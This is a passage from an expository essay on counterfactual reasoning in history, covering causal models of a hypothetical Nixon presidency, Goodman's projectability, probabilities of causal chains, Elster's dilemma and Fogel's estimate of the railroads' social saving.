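Context still has to settle what the laws leave open. If Charles Lindbergh had set out across the Atlantic with half as much fuel, he would not have made it. The antecedent does not specify what fills the rest of the tank, but we assume it is air. If we increase the mass of a moving particle, we can hold either its velocity or its momentum fixed, but not both.

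The answer can also depend on when we change the facts. In one of Maudlin's examples, a sniper kills a politician named Tom, who is standing two meters north of Sue. Would Sue have been killed if she had been standing two meters further north? If we move her there after the sniper fires, the bullet hits her. If we move her earlier, the sniper sees that he is not aiming at Tom and adjusts, and Sue survives. The question has no definite answer until we choose when to move her. If a meteor had killed Tom instead, the choice would have made no difference, because a meteor's path does not depend on who is standing where.

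The Nixon case resembles the sniper case because Khrushchev has almost two years to react to a different president if we change the vote in November 1960, but no time if we change the president in October 1962.

Maudlin adds a rule for events that depend on chance. Suppose a coin landed heads, and somebody across the room could have raised an arm just before the toss. If the laws leave the toss to chance, running them again from the changed moment could produce tails. But most people would say the coin would still have landed heads if the arm had been raised. Maudlin therefore keeps the actual outcome of a chance process unless the change has affected that process. If somebody had started the toss with the coin in a different position, we could no longer assume that it would land heads.

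Historians cannot carry out the third step as it stands, since nobody can calculate the politics of 1962 from the physical state of the world in 1960. But they can apply the idea behind the rule about chance, which is that a fact stays as it was if the change had no influence on it.

### Causal models

The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned this idea into a general method, which he set out in *Causality* (2000). A causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation shows how one variable depends on its direct causes, and variables whose causes lie outside the model have a value instead of an equation.

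For the match, let S be 1 if somebody scratches it and 0 otherwise. In the same way, let D stand for its being dry, O for there being enough oxygen, and L for its lighting. The model needs only one equation:

L = S × D × O

Nobody actually scratched the match, although it was dry and there was oxygen, so S is 0, D and O are 1, and L is 0. To evaluate a counterfactual, we first fill in the background values from what we know about the actual case, as we just did. We then set the antecedent by intervention, which means giving S the value 1 directly and ignoring whatever normally determines it. Finally, we recompute everything that depends on S. D and O do not depend on S, so they stay at 1, and L becomes 1, which means the match would have lit.

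To reach Goodman's unwanted conclusion, we hold L (lit) at 0, set S (struck) to 1, and solve for D (dry). The arithmetic is valid and gives a damp match. Pearl does not allow this step, because the equation describes what determines L, and whether the match lights has no influence on whether it was dry beforehand.

The model therefore determines which facts we can hold fixed. We can hold a fact fixed if no chain of causes leads to it from the antecedent. If such a chain exists, the fact may still be true, but we have to work out whether it is.

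### Nixon in a causal model

A model of the Nixon example needs five variables. E is 1 if an exile force is ready to land in Cuba in 1961, and P is 1 if Nixon is president. C is 1 if Castro rules Cuba in October 1962, M is 1 if Soviet missiles are there that month, and A is 1 if the United States bombs them.

The equations give the simplest form of the assumptions that create problems for the air-strike claim. Castro falls if Nixon is president and has an exile landing to rescue. Khrushchev sends missiles if Castro is still in power. The United States bombs the missiles if they are in Cuba and Nixon is president.

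| Variable | Equation | What happened | Nixon wins in 1960 | Nixon wins and Castro stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: exile force ready | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| P: Nixon is president | none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: Castro rules Cuba | C = 1 − (E × P) | 1 | 0 | 1 (set directly) |
| M: missiles in Cuba | M = C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A: air strike | A = P × M | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Changing only the election leaves the exile force in place, because the Eisenhower administration had started training it before anyone voted, but it removes Castro's rule and the missiles. Neither history includes an air strike, since Kennedy chose a blockade instead and Nixon has no missiles to bomb. The air strike appears only in the last column, where we have also intervened to keep Castro in power. That column shows what Nixon would have done about the missiles, which is easy to mistake for what would have happened if only the election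 had changed.

The model also settles the dispute between the author who holds Nixon's hawkishness fixed and the one who holds Castro's rule fixed and infers that Nixon would have been less hawkish. Castro's survival in 1962 could not have made Nixon less hawkish in April 1961. The second author reasons from an effect back to its cause, as Goodman did when he inferred from the absence of a flame that the match was damp.

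Setting P by intervention leaves the causes of the election result unchanged, which suits a scenario where Nixon wins by a few stray votes. If a foreign crisis won him the election instead, the model would need a separate variable for the crisis.

The equation for Castro is too strong, since Lebow claims only that Nixon might well have sent American forces. We can add a variable F, which is 1 if Nixon would have sent them and they would have succeeded, and change the equation to C = 1 − (E × P × F). We cannot read the value of F directly from the record, because Kennedy was president and events would have looked the same whether F was 0 or 1. If, for illustration, we put the chance that F is 1 at 60 percent, the chance of an air strike after a Nixon victory is at most 40 percent, even if Nixon was certain to bomb any missiles he found. The chance is lower still if Khrushchev might have kept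 his missiles at home. On Lebow's account, Khrushchev's plans depended partly on his opinion of Kennedy, so M depends on P directly as well as through Castro, and the model needs a direct link from P to M.

None of this shows whether the equations are correct. "M = C" already implies that there would have been no missiles without Castro. Pearl's method takes causal claims like this as given and calculates what follows from them. This stops Goodman's regress, because we consult a fixed list of equations instead of an endless series of further counterfactuals. But the method defines counterfactuals without circularity only if we can understand causation independently of counterfactuals. Many philosophers have instead used counterfactuals to explain causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes the simple theory, inspired by Hume and developed by Lewis,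 that one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Anyone who defines causation this way and then uses causal models to define counterfactuals is still defining counterfactuals in terms of counterfactuals, with causation as an intermediate step.

### What a historian has to list

Historians' readers already know a good deal about what influences what, and will readily grant that an American election does not change the geography of Cuba. A historian therefore does not need a definition of cotenability, as long as she lists the facts her argument holds fixed and gives a reason for each.

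A historian should begin by saying which question she is asking, because evidence cannot settle that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats W. V. Quine's example of Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. In a discussion of his ruthlessness, we might say that he would have used the atom bomb, and in a discussion of his choice of weapons, that he would have used catapults. Neither claim is mistaken about Caesar, because the first holds his ruthlessness fixed and the second holds fixed the kind of weapons he used.

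Once the question is clear, some facts need more defense than others. If the question is what would have happened had Nixon won a few more votes in 1960, the historian can justify holding the exile force fixed in one sentence, since it existed before the election. Khrushchev's continued hold on power came after the election, but a critic would have to explain how the American vote could have weakened it. To hold Castro's rule in October 1962 fixed, the historian needs evidence about what orders Nixon would have given in April 1961 and whether the forces available to him could have beaten Castro's army.

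The list of facts to hold fixed could go on forever, since even a match needs oxygen, a suitable surface and not too much wind to light. Fearon's restriction to differences that bear on the outcome keeps the list manageable. The historian has to defend only the facts that her conclusion depends on and that the antecedent could plausibly have changed. A critic who thinks she has left one out can name it and explain how the antecedent would have changed it. They can then argue about historical details, such as troops and orders, without first agreeing on a theory of counterfactuals.

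## Which generalizations can serve as connecting principles

A historian who has defended the facts she holds fixed still needs a generalization that leads from those facts to the outcome, and it is not enough for that generalization to be true. In Goodman's example, all the coins in his pocket on VE Day, 8 May 1945, were silver, but it does not follow that a particular penny would have been silver if it had been in his pocket that day. The penny would still have been copper, and the generalization about his pocket would have been false.

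We believe that dry, well-made matches light when scratched in enough oxygen, and we apply this belief to a match that nobody ever scratched. Goodman called a generalization lawlike if we are willing to accept it before checking all its cases, and so to use it to predict the rest. The generalization that all the coins in his pocket were silver was not lawlike, because the only way to establish it was to look at every coin, which left nothing to predict.

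In a later book, Goodman made the same distinction in terms of evidence. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to expect that the next piece will too, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think that the man next to him is one. Goodman called generalizations like the one about copper projectable.

A long record of confirming cases does not make a generalization projectable. Goodman invented the word "grue" for green things examined before a certain future date and blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green", but nobody expects the emeralds examined after that date to be blue. Goodman proposed preferring terms that people have already used in successful predictions. They have used "green" this way but not "grue", and it is less clear whether they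 have used "hawkish" this way.

The distinction matters for the claim that Nixon would have bombed the missiles. No American president ever ordered an air strike on a Soviet missile base. This might be true only because very few presidents had occasion to order one, in which case it is like the statement about Goodman's pocket and we can infer nothing about Nixon from it. But it might also be true because the fear of nuclear war restrained every president who considered such a strike. That fear would presumably have restrained Nixon too, which would make the claim much weaker. The generalization is true in either case, so we need evidence about why it is true.

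### What history has in place of laws

The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1942 that historians rely on general laws when they explain events, even if they never state those laws. *Hempel after 70 years* (2012) lists some of the regularities he had in mind. Some are psychological, some concern collective behavior (for example, groups migrate to regions with better living conditions), and some link growing discontent to the outbreak of revolution.

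Hempel conceded that most historical explanations are only "explanation sketches", which vaguely indicate the relevant laws and conditions and leave the rest to further research. In the revolution example, nobody can specify how much discontent is enough, or under what conditions, so we cannot use the principle to determine whether a revolution would still have occurred if bread had been a little cheaper. The principle in the Nixon example has the same weakness, since it does not specify how hawkish a president must be or which threats count.

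The psychologist Robyn Dawes set a stricter standard: a counterfactual inference is legitimate only if it rests on a system of statistical relationships for which we have reasonable evidence. Some historical work meets this standard. Lebow describes how Jay Winter estimated the ages of the British dead in the First World War. Winter used prewar Prudential life insurance records to calculate what the death rate at each age would have been from 1914 to 1918 without a war, then compared these rates with the actual ones. His connecting principle was that death rates would have continued the trend of the previous decade, which he could measure from the insurance records.

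Levy mentions American football, where analysts publish each team's probability of winning at every point in a game. Anyone asking what would have happened if the coach had called a different play can consult the results of earlier games in similar positions. Historians have no comparable set of results for a president's decision after discovering missiles.

George Breslauer, a specialist in Soviet politics, thinks it is unrealistic to demand established laws or theories in history and most of the social sciences. He argues that fifty years of intensive research on behavior have not produced any. Lebow agrees, and doubts that political scientists will ever settle which theories are good, since they do not even agree on what "cause" means.

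Lebow makes a similar objection to Dawes's statistical regularities. Richard Herrmann and Michael Fischerkeller examined the American literature on Iran and concluded that supposed base rates for another country's motives often reflected ideological conviction more than research. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein found the same problem in data on deterrence, where ideology affected which episodes researchers counted as cases and which they coded as successes for the West.

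Deterrence supplied one of the most influential connecting principles of the Cold War, that dictators back down when others show resolve and grow bolder when others give way. Policymakers took this lesson from the 1930s. Lebow points out that it is well established that appeasing Hitler failed, but the other half of the lesson depends on the counterfactual that Hitler would have held back if Britain and France had shown they were willing to fight. Lebow thinks Kennedy was mistaken to apply this principle to Khrushchev.

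Lebow concludes that we should judge counterfactuals by how people use them, whether or not they come from a theory. He compares them to epidemiologists' models, which assign arbitrary values to the virulence of HIV or the success rate of a treatment to see what would happen. But the comparison supports only part of his conclusion. Epidemiologists can choose any antecedent they like because they already have a reliable connecting principle in what he calls "robust equations" for the spread of disease. Historians can also take their antecedents from outside any theory, such as a wrong turn in Sarajevo, but they still need a reason to believe that the consequences they describe would follow.

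### Different principles for different links

Levy accepts that international relations has few well-established laws, but he thinks an argument about a single case can rely on contingent generalizations, which hold only under certain conditions. The historian can use a different generalization for each link in her argument, as long as each is well established in its own field and they are reasonably consistent with one another. Levy also rejects Dawes's insistence on statistics. Case studies of a leader's beliefs can support a link, as can documents recording what the leader intended to do if a given event occurred, provided the historian reads them critically.

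In the Nixon example, evidence about how presidents treat failing operations they have inherited could support the link to the Bay of Pigs. Military history could support the link to Castro's fall, and knowledge of Soviet policy could support the link to the absence of missiles. No single theory covers all three links, and Levy does not think one is needed.

The requirement of consistency still excludes some arguments. An author might argue that a tough President Nixon would have deterred Khrushchev from challenging him in Berlin, and then that Khrushchev would have sent missiles to Cuba to protect it from Nixon. The first claim depends on resolve discouraging Soviet risk-taking, and the second on resolve provoking it. Both might be right in different circumstances, but the author would have to identify those circumstances and show that they held.

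Levy also rules out principles invented for a single case. He insists that a principle must have implications we can test somewhere in the real world. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin call this requirement projectability and include it among the six criteria of their test for historians.

Some of the best evidence of this kind concerns political leaders. Levy cites a study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Whether an attempt succeeds depends largely on luck, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. Jones and Olken found that successful attempts affected the likelihood of war and of institutional change, while failed ones did not. This supports the general assumption that it matters who is in office, but it does not show what a particular leader would have done.

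Nixon's presidency, which began in 1969, offers an unusual chance to test the principle. That April North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing all 31 people aboard, and Nixon did not retaliate with force. In September 1970 American aircraft photographed what looked like a Soviet submarine base under construction at Cienfuegos, in Cuba, and his administration dealt with it through private diplomacy. But in 1972 he mined the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong while Soviet ships were in the harbor. This mixed record does not support a simple rule that a hawkish president turns to force first.

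A defender of the air-strike claim can reply that the Soviet Union had far more nuclear weapons in 1970 than in 1962, and that a submarine base was less alarming than missiles already on the island. These distinctions are reasonable, but each one narrows the principle. If the defender keeps adding distinctions to exclude counterexamples, the principle will eventually apply only to Nixon in October 1962. It will then merely repeat the air-strike claim in general terms, with no actual case left to test it on.

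### From "would" to "would probably"

Few generalizations about politics hold without exception. If hawkish presidents usually respond to such threats with force, we can conclude at most that Nixon would probably have ordered an air strike. Hájek argues in *Most Counterfactuals are False* that even an extremely high probability does not entitle us to drop the word "probably".

Hájek's example is a coin that nobody ever tosses. Suppose the result of a toss would be pure chance, with only a one-in-a-million probability of tails. Hájek thinks it is still false that the coin would land heads if somebody tossed it, because nothing settles how the toss would turn out.

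A probability of 0.999999 is not high enough to justify saying that something would happen. Hájek applies this standard to 100 million tosses of a coin that has a 0.999999 probability of landing heads. By this standard, each toss would land heads, so the coin would land heads every time. But we should expect about 100 tails, and the probability of getting none is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The same standard therefore also implies that the coin would not land heads every time, which is a contradiction. A higher threshold does not help, because we can repeat the argument with a more biased coin and more tosses.

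The contradiction depends on two assumptions. One is that a high enough probability makes a "would" statement true. The other is that if q would happen and r would happen, then both would happen. Hájek considers the second much more plausible and gives up the first. Since quantum mechanics apparently leaves a tiny chance of almost anything, he concludes that most everyday counterfactuals are false, including "if I were to jump, I would come down". He thinks we can still reasonably assert most of them.

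Historians can ignore the chance that a bomb will pass through the ground and come out in China, but the chances in their own arguments are far greater than one in a million. If there was one chance in three that Nixon would have kept American troops out of the Bay of Pigs, then it is clearly misleading to say that "he would have sent them".

Edgington (2008) argues instead that someone who asserts a counterfactual expresses a judgment about how likely the consequent was, usually as of some earlier time, on the supposition that the antecedent held. In her view, the counterfactual itself is neither true nor false. Hájek's coin then presents no difficulty. We can be almost certain of heads on any given toss and also almost certain that the 100 million tosses would include some tails, because the small chances of tails add up.

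The likelihood Edgington has in mind can differ from what people believed at the time. Someone who lost money to a swindler will not say afterward that the investment was very likely to make a fortune, only that he thought it was. This likelihood can also differ from what we would infer now from everything that has happened since.

Hájek and Edgington disagree about whether counterfactuals can be true, but on either view, a historian whose connecting principle is only probable should write "would probably" and give some idea of how probable. Causal claims that depend on counterfactuals must be weakened too. The historian can claim that war would have been less likely without some factor, but not that there would have been no war.

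### The probability of a chain

Probable links become a serious problem when an argument needs several of them. Suppose the antecedent A leads to the consequent through a series of steps S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ, where Sₙ is the consequent itself. The probability that all of them happen, given A, is:

P(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ | A) = P(S₁ | A) × P(S₂ | A, S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | A, S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Each step has a probability that assumes the antecedent and all the earlier steps.

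Lebow illustrates the effect with Mozart, who died in 1791 at 35. Suppose someone claims that if Mozart had lived to 65, there would have been no world war and no Holocaust, because he would have developed a new "postclassicist" style that other composers, artists and writers would have imitated. This would have kept Romanticism in check and the political ideas of the Enlightenment alive. Nationalism would then have been weaker, and Germany and Austria-Hungary would have developed differently.

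Lebow counts at least five steps here. If each has a probability of 0.5, the whole chain has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. He points out that the last step hides several others, such as reforms that hold Austria-Hungary together. With eight steps the probability is 0.5⁸, or about 0.004, though Lebow prints .003.

The result is very sensitive to the probability of each step, as the following figures show.

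| Probability of each step, given the earlier ones | Four steps | Five steps | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

A chain of eight steps can be more likely than not, but only if the historian has very good evidence for every step.

Lebow counts Mozart's survival to old age as the first of five steps and, at 0.5 each, gets a probability of 0.03. This is the probability, judged in advance, that Mozart would live and the other four steps would follow. But a claim about what would have happened if Mozart had lived takes his survival, the antecedent, for granted. The probability of the remaining four steps is about 0.06, twice Lebow's figure.

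A more common mistake is to estimate the probability of each step separately, without assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and then multiply. Romanticism is much more likely to lose ground if artists all over Europe have already taken up a rival style. Suppose that Mozart, having lived, has a 0.5 probability of developing the new style, and that each later step has a probability of 0.8 if the previous step has happened and 0.2 if it has not. Considered separately, each of the four steps has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying these gives about 0.06. The correct probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26.

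This mistake can make a chain look a quarter as likely as it is. It can also make a chain look too likely, as in the Nixon example. Suppose an author gives a probability of 0.7 that Nixon would have bombed Soviet missiles in Cuba, and treats the missiles as certain because they were in fact there. The author has assumed, without checking, that the missiles are cotenable with a Nixon victory, and so gives the air strike a probability of 0.7. But the formula requires the probability of the missiles being there given that Nixon was president. If there was a 60 percent chance that he would have removed Castro first, the probability of an air strike is at most 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28.

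Even 0.28 is probably too high. If Nixon had been president and Castro had survived, a likely reason is that Nixon had decided against sending troops in 1961. This more cautious Nixon would be less likely to bomb the missiles in 1962. If we put the probability of a strike at 0.3, the result falls to 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12. Castro's survival is evidence about what Nixon did only in the alternative histories where Nixon was president.

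These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones. The calculation is still useful because an author doing it has to state which conditions each estimate assumes.

### Several routes to the same outcome

The formula gives the probability of one particular path, but an outcome may be much more likely than any single path to it. "No world war and no Holocaust" is a broad outcome that Europe could have reached in many ways, most of them unrelated to music.

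Lebow warns that the low probability of compound counterfactuals does not show that actual history was inevitable. The actual path from 1791 to the world wars was also long, and it may have been just as improbable in advance. If so, most histories would lack these wars whether Mozart lived or died in 1791. The claim that the wars would not have happened had Mozart lived might then be probable even though his music made no difference, much as Cleopatra's nose might have changed history without being a cause of the First World War. To give postclassicism any credit for the peace, an author would have to show that Mozart's survival made peace more likely.

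For this reason Lebow asks authors to say whether they are predicting one specific world, a set of worlds that share a feature, or any world that differs from ours in a certain respect. The last is usually the easiest to defend. Lebow attributes a similar fallback to Fearon, who suggests that even when we cannot say what would have happened without x, we may be able to show that it would not have been y.

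Readers often find a detailed story more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Lebow cites an experiment in which Lee Ross and colleagues gave people descriptions of what might happen to patients after therapy. Those who had read the descriptions considered the events more likely than a control group did, even after the researchers told everyone that the descriptions were hypothetical. Levy recommends a moderate degree of detail, because a very vague claim is hard to assess and a very specific one is unlikely to be right.

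### How far a chain can reach

Fearon's 1991 article advised supposing as few changes as possible. He later proposed a stricter limit, the proximity rule. Levy quotes him as saying that we should assess a counterfactual only if it involves well-understood mechanisms over a range of time and space "small enough that multiple mechanisms do not interact, yielding chaos".

He illustrated it with cellular automata, simple systems of cells in which each cell's next state depends on a fixed rule and the states of its neighbors. Anyone who knows the rule can work out a cell's next state. But changing one cell at the start may make the pattern many steps later entirely different, and often the only way to find out is to work through every step.

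This difficulty is separate from the one about multiplying probabilities. Every step in such a system is certain, so the product of the probabilities is 1 however long the chain. But a small mistake about the starting position can ruin a long prediction, even for someone who knows the rule perfectly. Historians do not know the rules perfectly, and they cannot rerun the system to see what happens.

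Lebow rejects the proximity rule. He takes it to require an antecedent that brings about the intended consequent and little else, and objects that almost any change has many consequences. In his view, a counterfactual powerful enough to test a theory but making only one small change in reality is "probably an oxymoron". Theories of international relations mostly concern things like forms of government and the balance of power. To test one by imagining a democratic Russia after 1918, we would probably have to change the country's economy, class structure and ideology, and perhaps the outcomes of its wars. The small changes that are easy to imagine, such as an undelivered message or a leader's illness, usually fall outside any political theory.

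He also quotes the political scientist Steven Weber, who complains that the rule encourages scholars to vary only the factors they think they already understand. Weber adds that we would have to understand events almost completely to know which changes are minimal, and that if we understood them that well, we would no longer need counterfactuals.

Weber's last point is unconvincing. We can answer whether a particular match would have lit because we understand matches very well, and that understanding does not make the question pointless. His complaint about familiar factors is stronger, because a discipline that followed the rule strictly would never consider many of the questions that people most want historians to answer. But a question can be important even if nobody can answer it with confidence. Lebow himself prefers to use counterfactuals mainly to make scholars more aware that events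 could have gone differently. A long chain may serve that purpose, since it only has to describe a possibility, but it is much weaker support for a claim about what would have happened.

Levy keeps the rule but treats it as a matter of degree. He allows longer chains if the author admits how much less certain their outcomes are. He also notes that some things, such as the overall value of the stock market, are easier to predict over a long period than a short one. The number of uncertain steps and how well we understand each one therefore matter more than the number of years.

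By this standard, it is much easier to judge whether Nixon would have sent American forces to the Bay of Pigs than whether he would have ordered the air strike. The decision about the landing came early in the presidency and was largely up to the president. An air strike would have depended on the outcome of that decision and on how Khrushchev would have responded to Nixon as president.

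## Elster's dilemma and the case of America without railroads

A vague connecting principle settles very little about what would have happened, so historians might seem to need the strongest theories they can find. The social theorist Jon Elster described a difficulty with this in *Logic and Society* (1978). A theory that is strong enough to show what would have followed from a change may also imply that the change could not have happened. His argument depends on four premises:

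- The antecedent of a historical counterfactual does not lead to its consequent by logic alone, so the historian needs a theory to connect them.
- We can trust what the theory implies about an altered society only if it correctly describes how the actual society worked.
- The antecedent concerns the same society. The more the theory explains about that society, the more likely it is to explain why the antecedent was false.
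- If the theory implies that the antecedent had to be false, given what had already happened, nobody can combine the two without contradiction.

A weaker theory allows the antecedent, but it may also allow several different outcomes. The historian needs a theory weak enough to allow the antecedent but strong enough to determine the outcome, and such a theory may not exist.

Suppose a theory of American politics could show, from the state of the country in 1960, exactly what President Nixon would have done about Cuba. It would have to cover voters and parties as well as presidents, and it would probably also imply that Kennedy was going to win. A theory that covers only how presidents respond to threats is consistent with either man winning, but it settles much less about the air strike.

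Norkus (1998), in *Counterfactuals in Historiography*, discusses this argument as Elster's "basic paradox of counterfactuals" and thinks that working historians can ignore it. Every explanation starts from initial conditions that the theory takes as given. The paradox would trouble historians only if their theory explained all of its own initial conditions, and no empirical theory of society does.

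Norkus is right that historians are unlikely to meet an outright contradiction. But even a theory that leaves much unexplained can restrict which antecedents its user may suppose. Economists assume that people usually choose the cheaper way to ship goods. Railroads were cheaper than boats on most of the important American routes by 1890, so this assumption helps explain why Americans used them. An economist who relies on it cannot also suppose that Americans knew how to build railroads and were free to do so but chose not to. She has to suppose that nobody invented them or that something prevented their construction, and either supposition may change other things too.

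### Where the two histories part

Elster therefore asked historians to find not only an antecedent that their theory allows but also a branching point, a moment in real history from which events could have led to the altered state. Corfield, in *counterfactual*, reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Elazar Weinryb quotes Elster's demand for "a permitted trajectory" to a state in which the antecedent and the consequent both hold. The trajectory must be consistent with the theory, so the historian cannot rely on a miracle to reach the altered state.

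A Nixon victory in 1960 has an obvious branching point on election day, when a few more votes would have been enough. An America without railroads in 1890 has no branching point near that date, because the country already had a national rail network by then. Weinryb concludes that a historian would have to start from about 1830, when railroads arrived in the United States, and follow the altered history for sixty years, which he calls "a huge task".

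The date of the branching point determines which facts need defending. A writer who removes the railroads in 1890 can take for granted that Chicago was a great grain market. A writer who removes them in 1830 has to defend that fact, because Chicago's growth came later and may have depended on railroads. Finding one path that the theory permits from the branching point to a prosperous America without railroads would show only that the country might have prospered. To say that it would have, the historian has to show that most of the other permitted paths from that point also lead to prosperity.

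In a causal model, the modeler avoids the contradiction by intervening on the railroads directly, regardless of what normally produces them. The modeler must still decide when the intervention happens and what else it would disturb.

### Fogel's calculation

Weinryb and Elster had in mind the work of the economic historian Robert Fogel, who shared the 1993 Nobel Prize in economics. When he began it, historians widely believed that railroads had made American growth possible. Fogel (1962) replied in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth* that their evidence showed only that the railroads and the economy had grown together.

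Even the railroads' victory over the canals does not show that railroads saved the country much money. Fogel imagined a Chicago wheat shipper who makes nine cents profit on a bushel worth ninety cents. If a railroad saves him two cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22 percent, which is a strong reason to abandon boats. But the same saving on all the wheat that left the region in 1890 would total only $3.3 million.

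Fogel called what the country saves in this way the "social saving" of the railroads. It is the difference between what it cost to ship a set of goods and what it would have cost to ship the same goods between the same places without railroads. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, gives a general formula, which in slightly different notation is:

social saving = (c₀ − c₁) × Q₁

Here c₁ is the cost of moving a ton with the innovation, c₀ is the cost without it, and Q₁ is the number of tons people moved once they had it.

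Fogel first applied this to the wheat, corn, beef and pork that went from the large markets of the Midwest to the cities of the East and South in 1890. He held the tonnage and the cities at each end fixed. He assumed that boats would still charge roughly their 1890 rates however much they carried, and that labor and capital not needed for transport would stay fully employed.

Moving a ton one mile by wagon cost about 25 cents, compared with less than a cent by rail. Fogel estimated that railroads would have saved about $4 billion, more than a third of the gross national product (GNP), if wagons had been the only alternative. But all the Midwestern markets were on navigable water. So were 39 of the 43 most important destinations, counting seven on waterways that had fallen out of use because of competition from the railroads.

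Water freight rates per ton-mile were lower than rail rates. Fogel estimated that sending everything by water would have cost $38 million less in freight charges alone, even though the routes were longer. He then added the costs that those charges left out.

| Item | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Water freight charges minus actual freight charges | −38 |
| Extra cargo losses | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
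| Larger stocks, because boats were slow and waterways closed in winter | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from the water | 20 |
| Capital costs of canals and river works that taxpayers had borne | 18 |
| Social saving | 70 |

The largest item concerns the most familiar argument against canals, that they froze. Fogel complained that nobody could answer this argument until someone put a price on the delay. He supposed that eastern cities would have kept half a year's shipments in storage, five months' worth for the winter closure and one for slower travel. The extra stock would have been worth about $297 million. Interest on it at 6 percent comes to $18 million a year, and storage adds $30 million.

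GNP in 1890 was about $12 billion, so a saving of $70 million was about 0.6 percent of it. Fogel calculated that even if the railroads had carried these goods for nothing, the saving would have reached only 1.3 percent.

Railroads mattered more on the journey from the farm to the Midwestern market, because without a railroad nearby many farmers would have needed wagons to reach a waterway. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Fogel estimated the saving on this trade in two ways. In one, he calculated the cost of hauling all the same crops from all the same farms without railroads. Davis reports in a review essay on the book that this method put the saving at up to 2.8 percent of GNP.

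The other method is based on the fact that nobody would pay more to haul a crop than the crop was worth. Fogel assumed that farmers would have abandoned land more than forty miles from navigable water, and he counted the rent on that land as lost. *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (Donaldson and Hornbeck 2013) breaks his figure down into about $154 million in lost rent and at most $94 million in extra haulage costs for land still in use. Together these come to 2.1 percent of GNP.

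Both estimates fall if Americans would have replaced some of the missing railroads. Fogel argued that 37 more canals, totaling 5,000 miles, would have been worth building, and that people would have improved more country roads. Davis reports that these changes lower the estimates to 1.2 and 1.0 percent.

Fogel had not expected such small numbers. According to *A Cliometric Counterfactual* (Diebolt and Haupert, 2017), he first thought he had made an error, and became convinced he was right while looking for it. Fritz Redlich doubted that the work was history at all and called it "fictitious quasi-history".

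### Conditions that Fogel knew were false

Fogel's calculation fails the cotenability requirement if we read it as a description of what would have happened. Without railroads, farmers would not have sent the same wheat from the same cities to the same customers. Fogel himself expected that some farming would have moved from the Midwest to the East and South, and that different cities would have become important markets.

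Fogel held the shipments fixed anyway because he wanted an upper limit on the loss. Suppose a merchant sends 100 tons by rail at $1 a ton, and water transport costs $2 a ton. The social saving is $100. Without the railroad he might send only 50 tons, which would cost him $50 more than sending them by rail. He would also lose the net benefit of sending the other 50 tons by rail, but that must be less than $1 a ton, since he is unwilling to pay the extra dollar. So he loses less than $100. If his shipments are inversely proportional to the price, his loss is $69 by the formulas in Leunig.

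A historian can therefore use a condition that is not cotenable with the antecedent if she can show in which direction it distorts the result. A shrinking wheat trade, which Fogel's critics could point to, would by itself only make the true loss smaller than his figure. This defense depends on another connecting principle, that people's adjustments to higher costs leave society no worse off than if everyone had carried on as before and paid those costs.

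Leunig thinks Fogel needed only an upper limit, because Fogel's real aim was to show that railroads were not indispensable. If they could have contributed at most a few percent of GNP, the exact figure doesn't matter for that purpose.

### The motor-vehicle objection

Elster's best-known criticism of Fogel concerns a further suggestion in the 1964 book. According to National Review's *Why Robert Fogel Is My Hero*, Fogel suggested that without railroads, inventors would probably have developed the internal combustion engine much sooner. Cars and trucks could then have replaced horse-drawn wagons decades before the end of the nineteenth century.

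Elster objected that a society with the technology to build motor vehicles could also have built railroads. Early trucks are therefore not cotenable with the absence of railroads. Later writers, including Tetlock and Belkin, have used this as a standard example of a counterfactual that fails the cotenability requirement.

The objection is a good one. Steam locomotives were hauling freight in the 1820s, and practical motor cars did not appear until the 1880s. To build motor cars decades earlier, engineers would have needed better engines and metalworking, and with those they could easily have put an engine on rails.

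A defender of Fogel could say that people sometimes have a technology without using it. Inventors in Britain built steam-powered road vehicles in the early nineteenth century, and one operator, Dance, ran a service between Gloucester and Cheltenham. *Technological Failures in the History of Capitalism* reports a consensus among historians that these vehicles failed because the trusts that ran the toll roads charged them discriminatory tolls. Something similar might have stopped the railroads but not road vehicles. But the defender would have to say what it was and when it began, as Elster's demand for a branching point requires.

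Fogel's suggestion also depends on the doubtful connecting principle that railroads had reduced the reward for inventing something better than a wagon. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimated how much American farmers would have gained from cheaper wagon transport, with and without railroads. With railroads, farmers would still have gained most of the benefit, since they had to get their crops to the station. Donaldson and Hornbeck infer that railroads did little to discourage better country roads, and perhaps little to delay motor trucks.

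None of this affects the percentages, because motor vehicles do not appear in any of the calculations behind them. In the 1962 article, Fogel says he is estimating what the shipments would have cost "with only boats and wagons", and each cost he adds is a cost of using one or the other. According to Leunig, this article became the second chapter of the book essentially unchanged. The 2.1 percent for the farm trade comes from waterways, wagons and the rent of abandoned land, and the lower estimates add canals and better roads.

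The nearest thing to an exception is another claim in National Review's summary, that with more canals and "reduced trucking rates", farmers as far as eighty miles from water could have stayed in business and the country would have lost only 4 percent of the farmland in use in 1890. Cheaper trucking could mean motor trucks or just wagons on better roads. The estimate of 2.1 percent does not use the 4 percent figure, since it is based on a limit of forty miles and no new canals.

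Elster refuted Fogel's suggestion that motor vehicles would have made up for the missing railroads, but his objection is not a reason to reject Fogel's estimates of 0.6 or 2.1 percent.

### The steamboats

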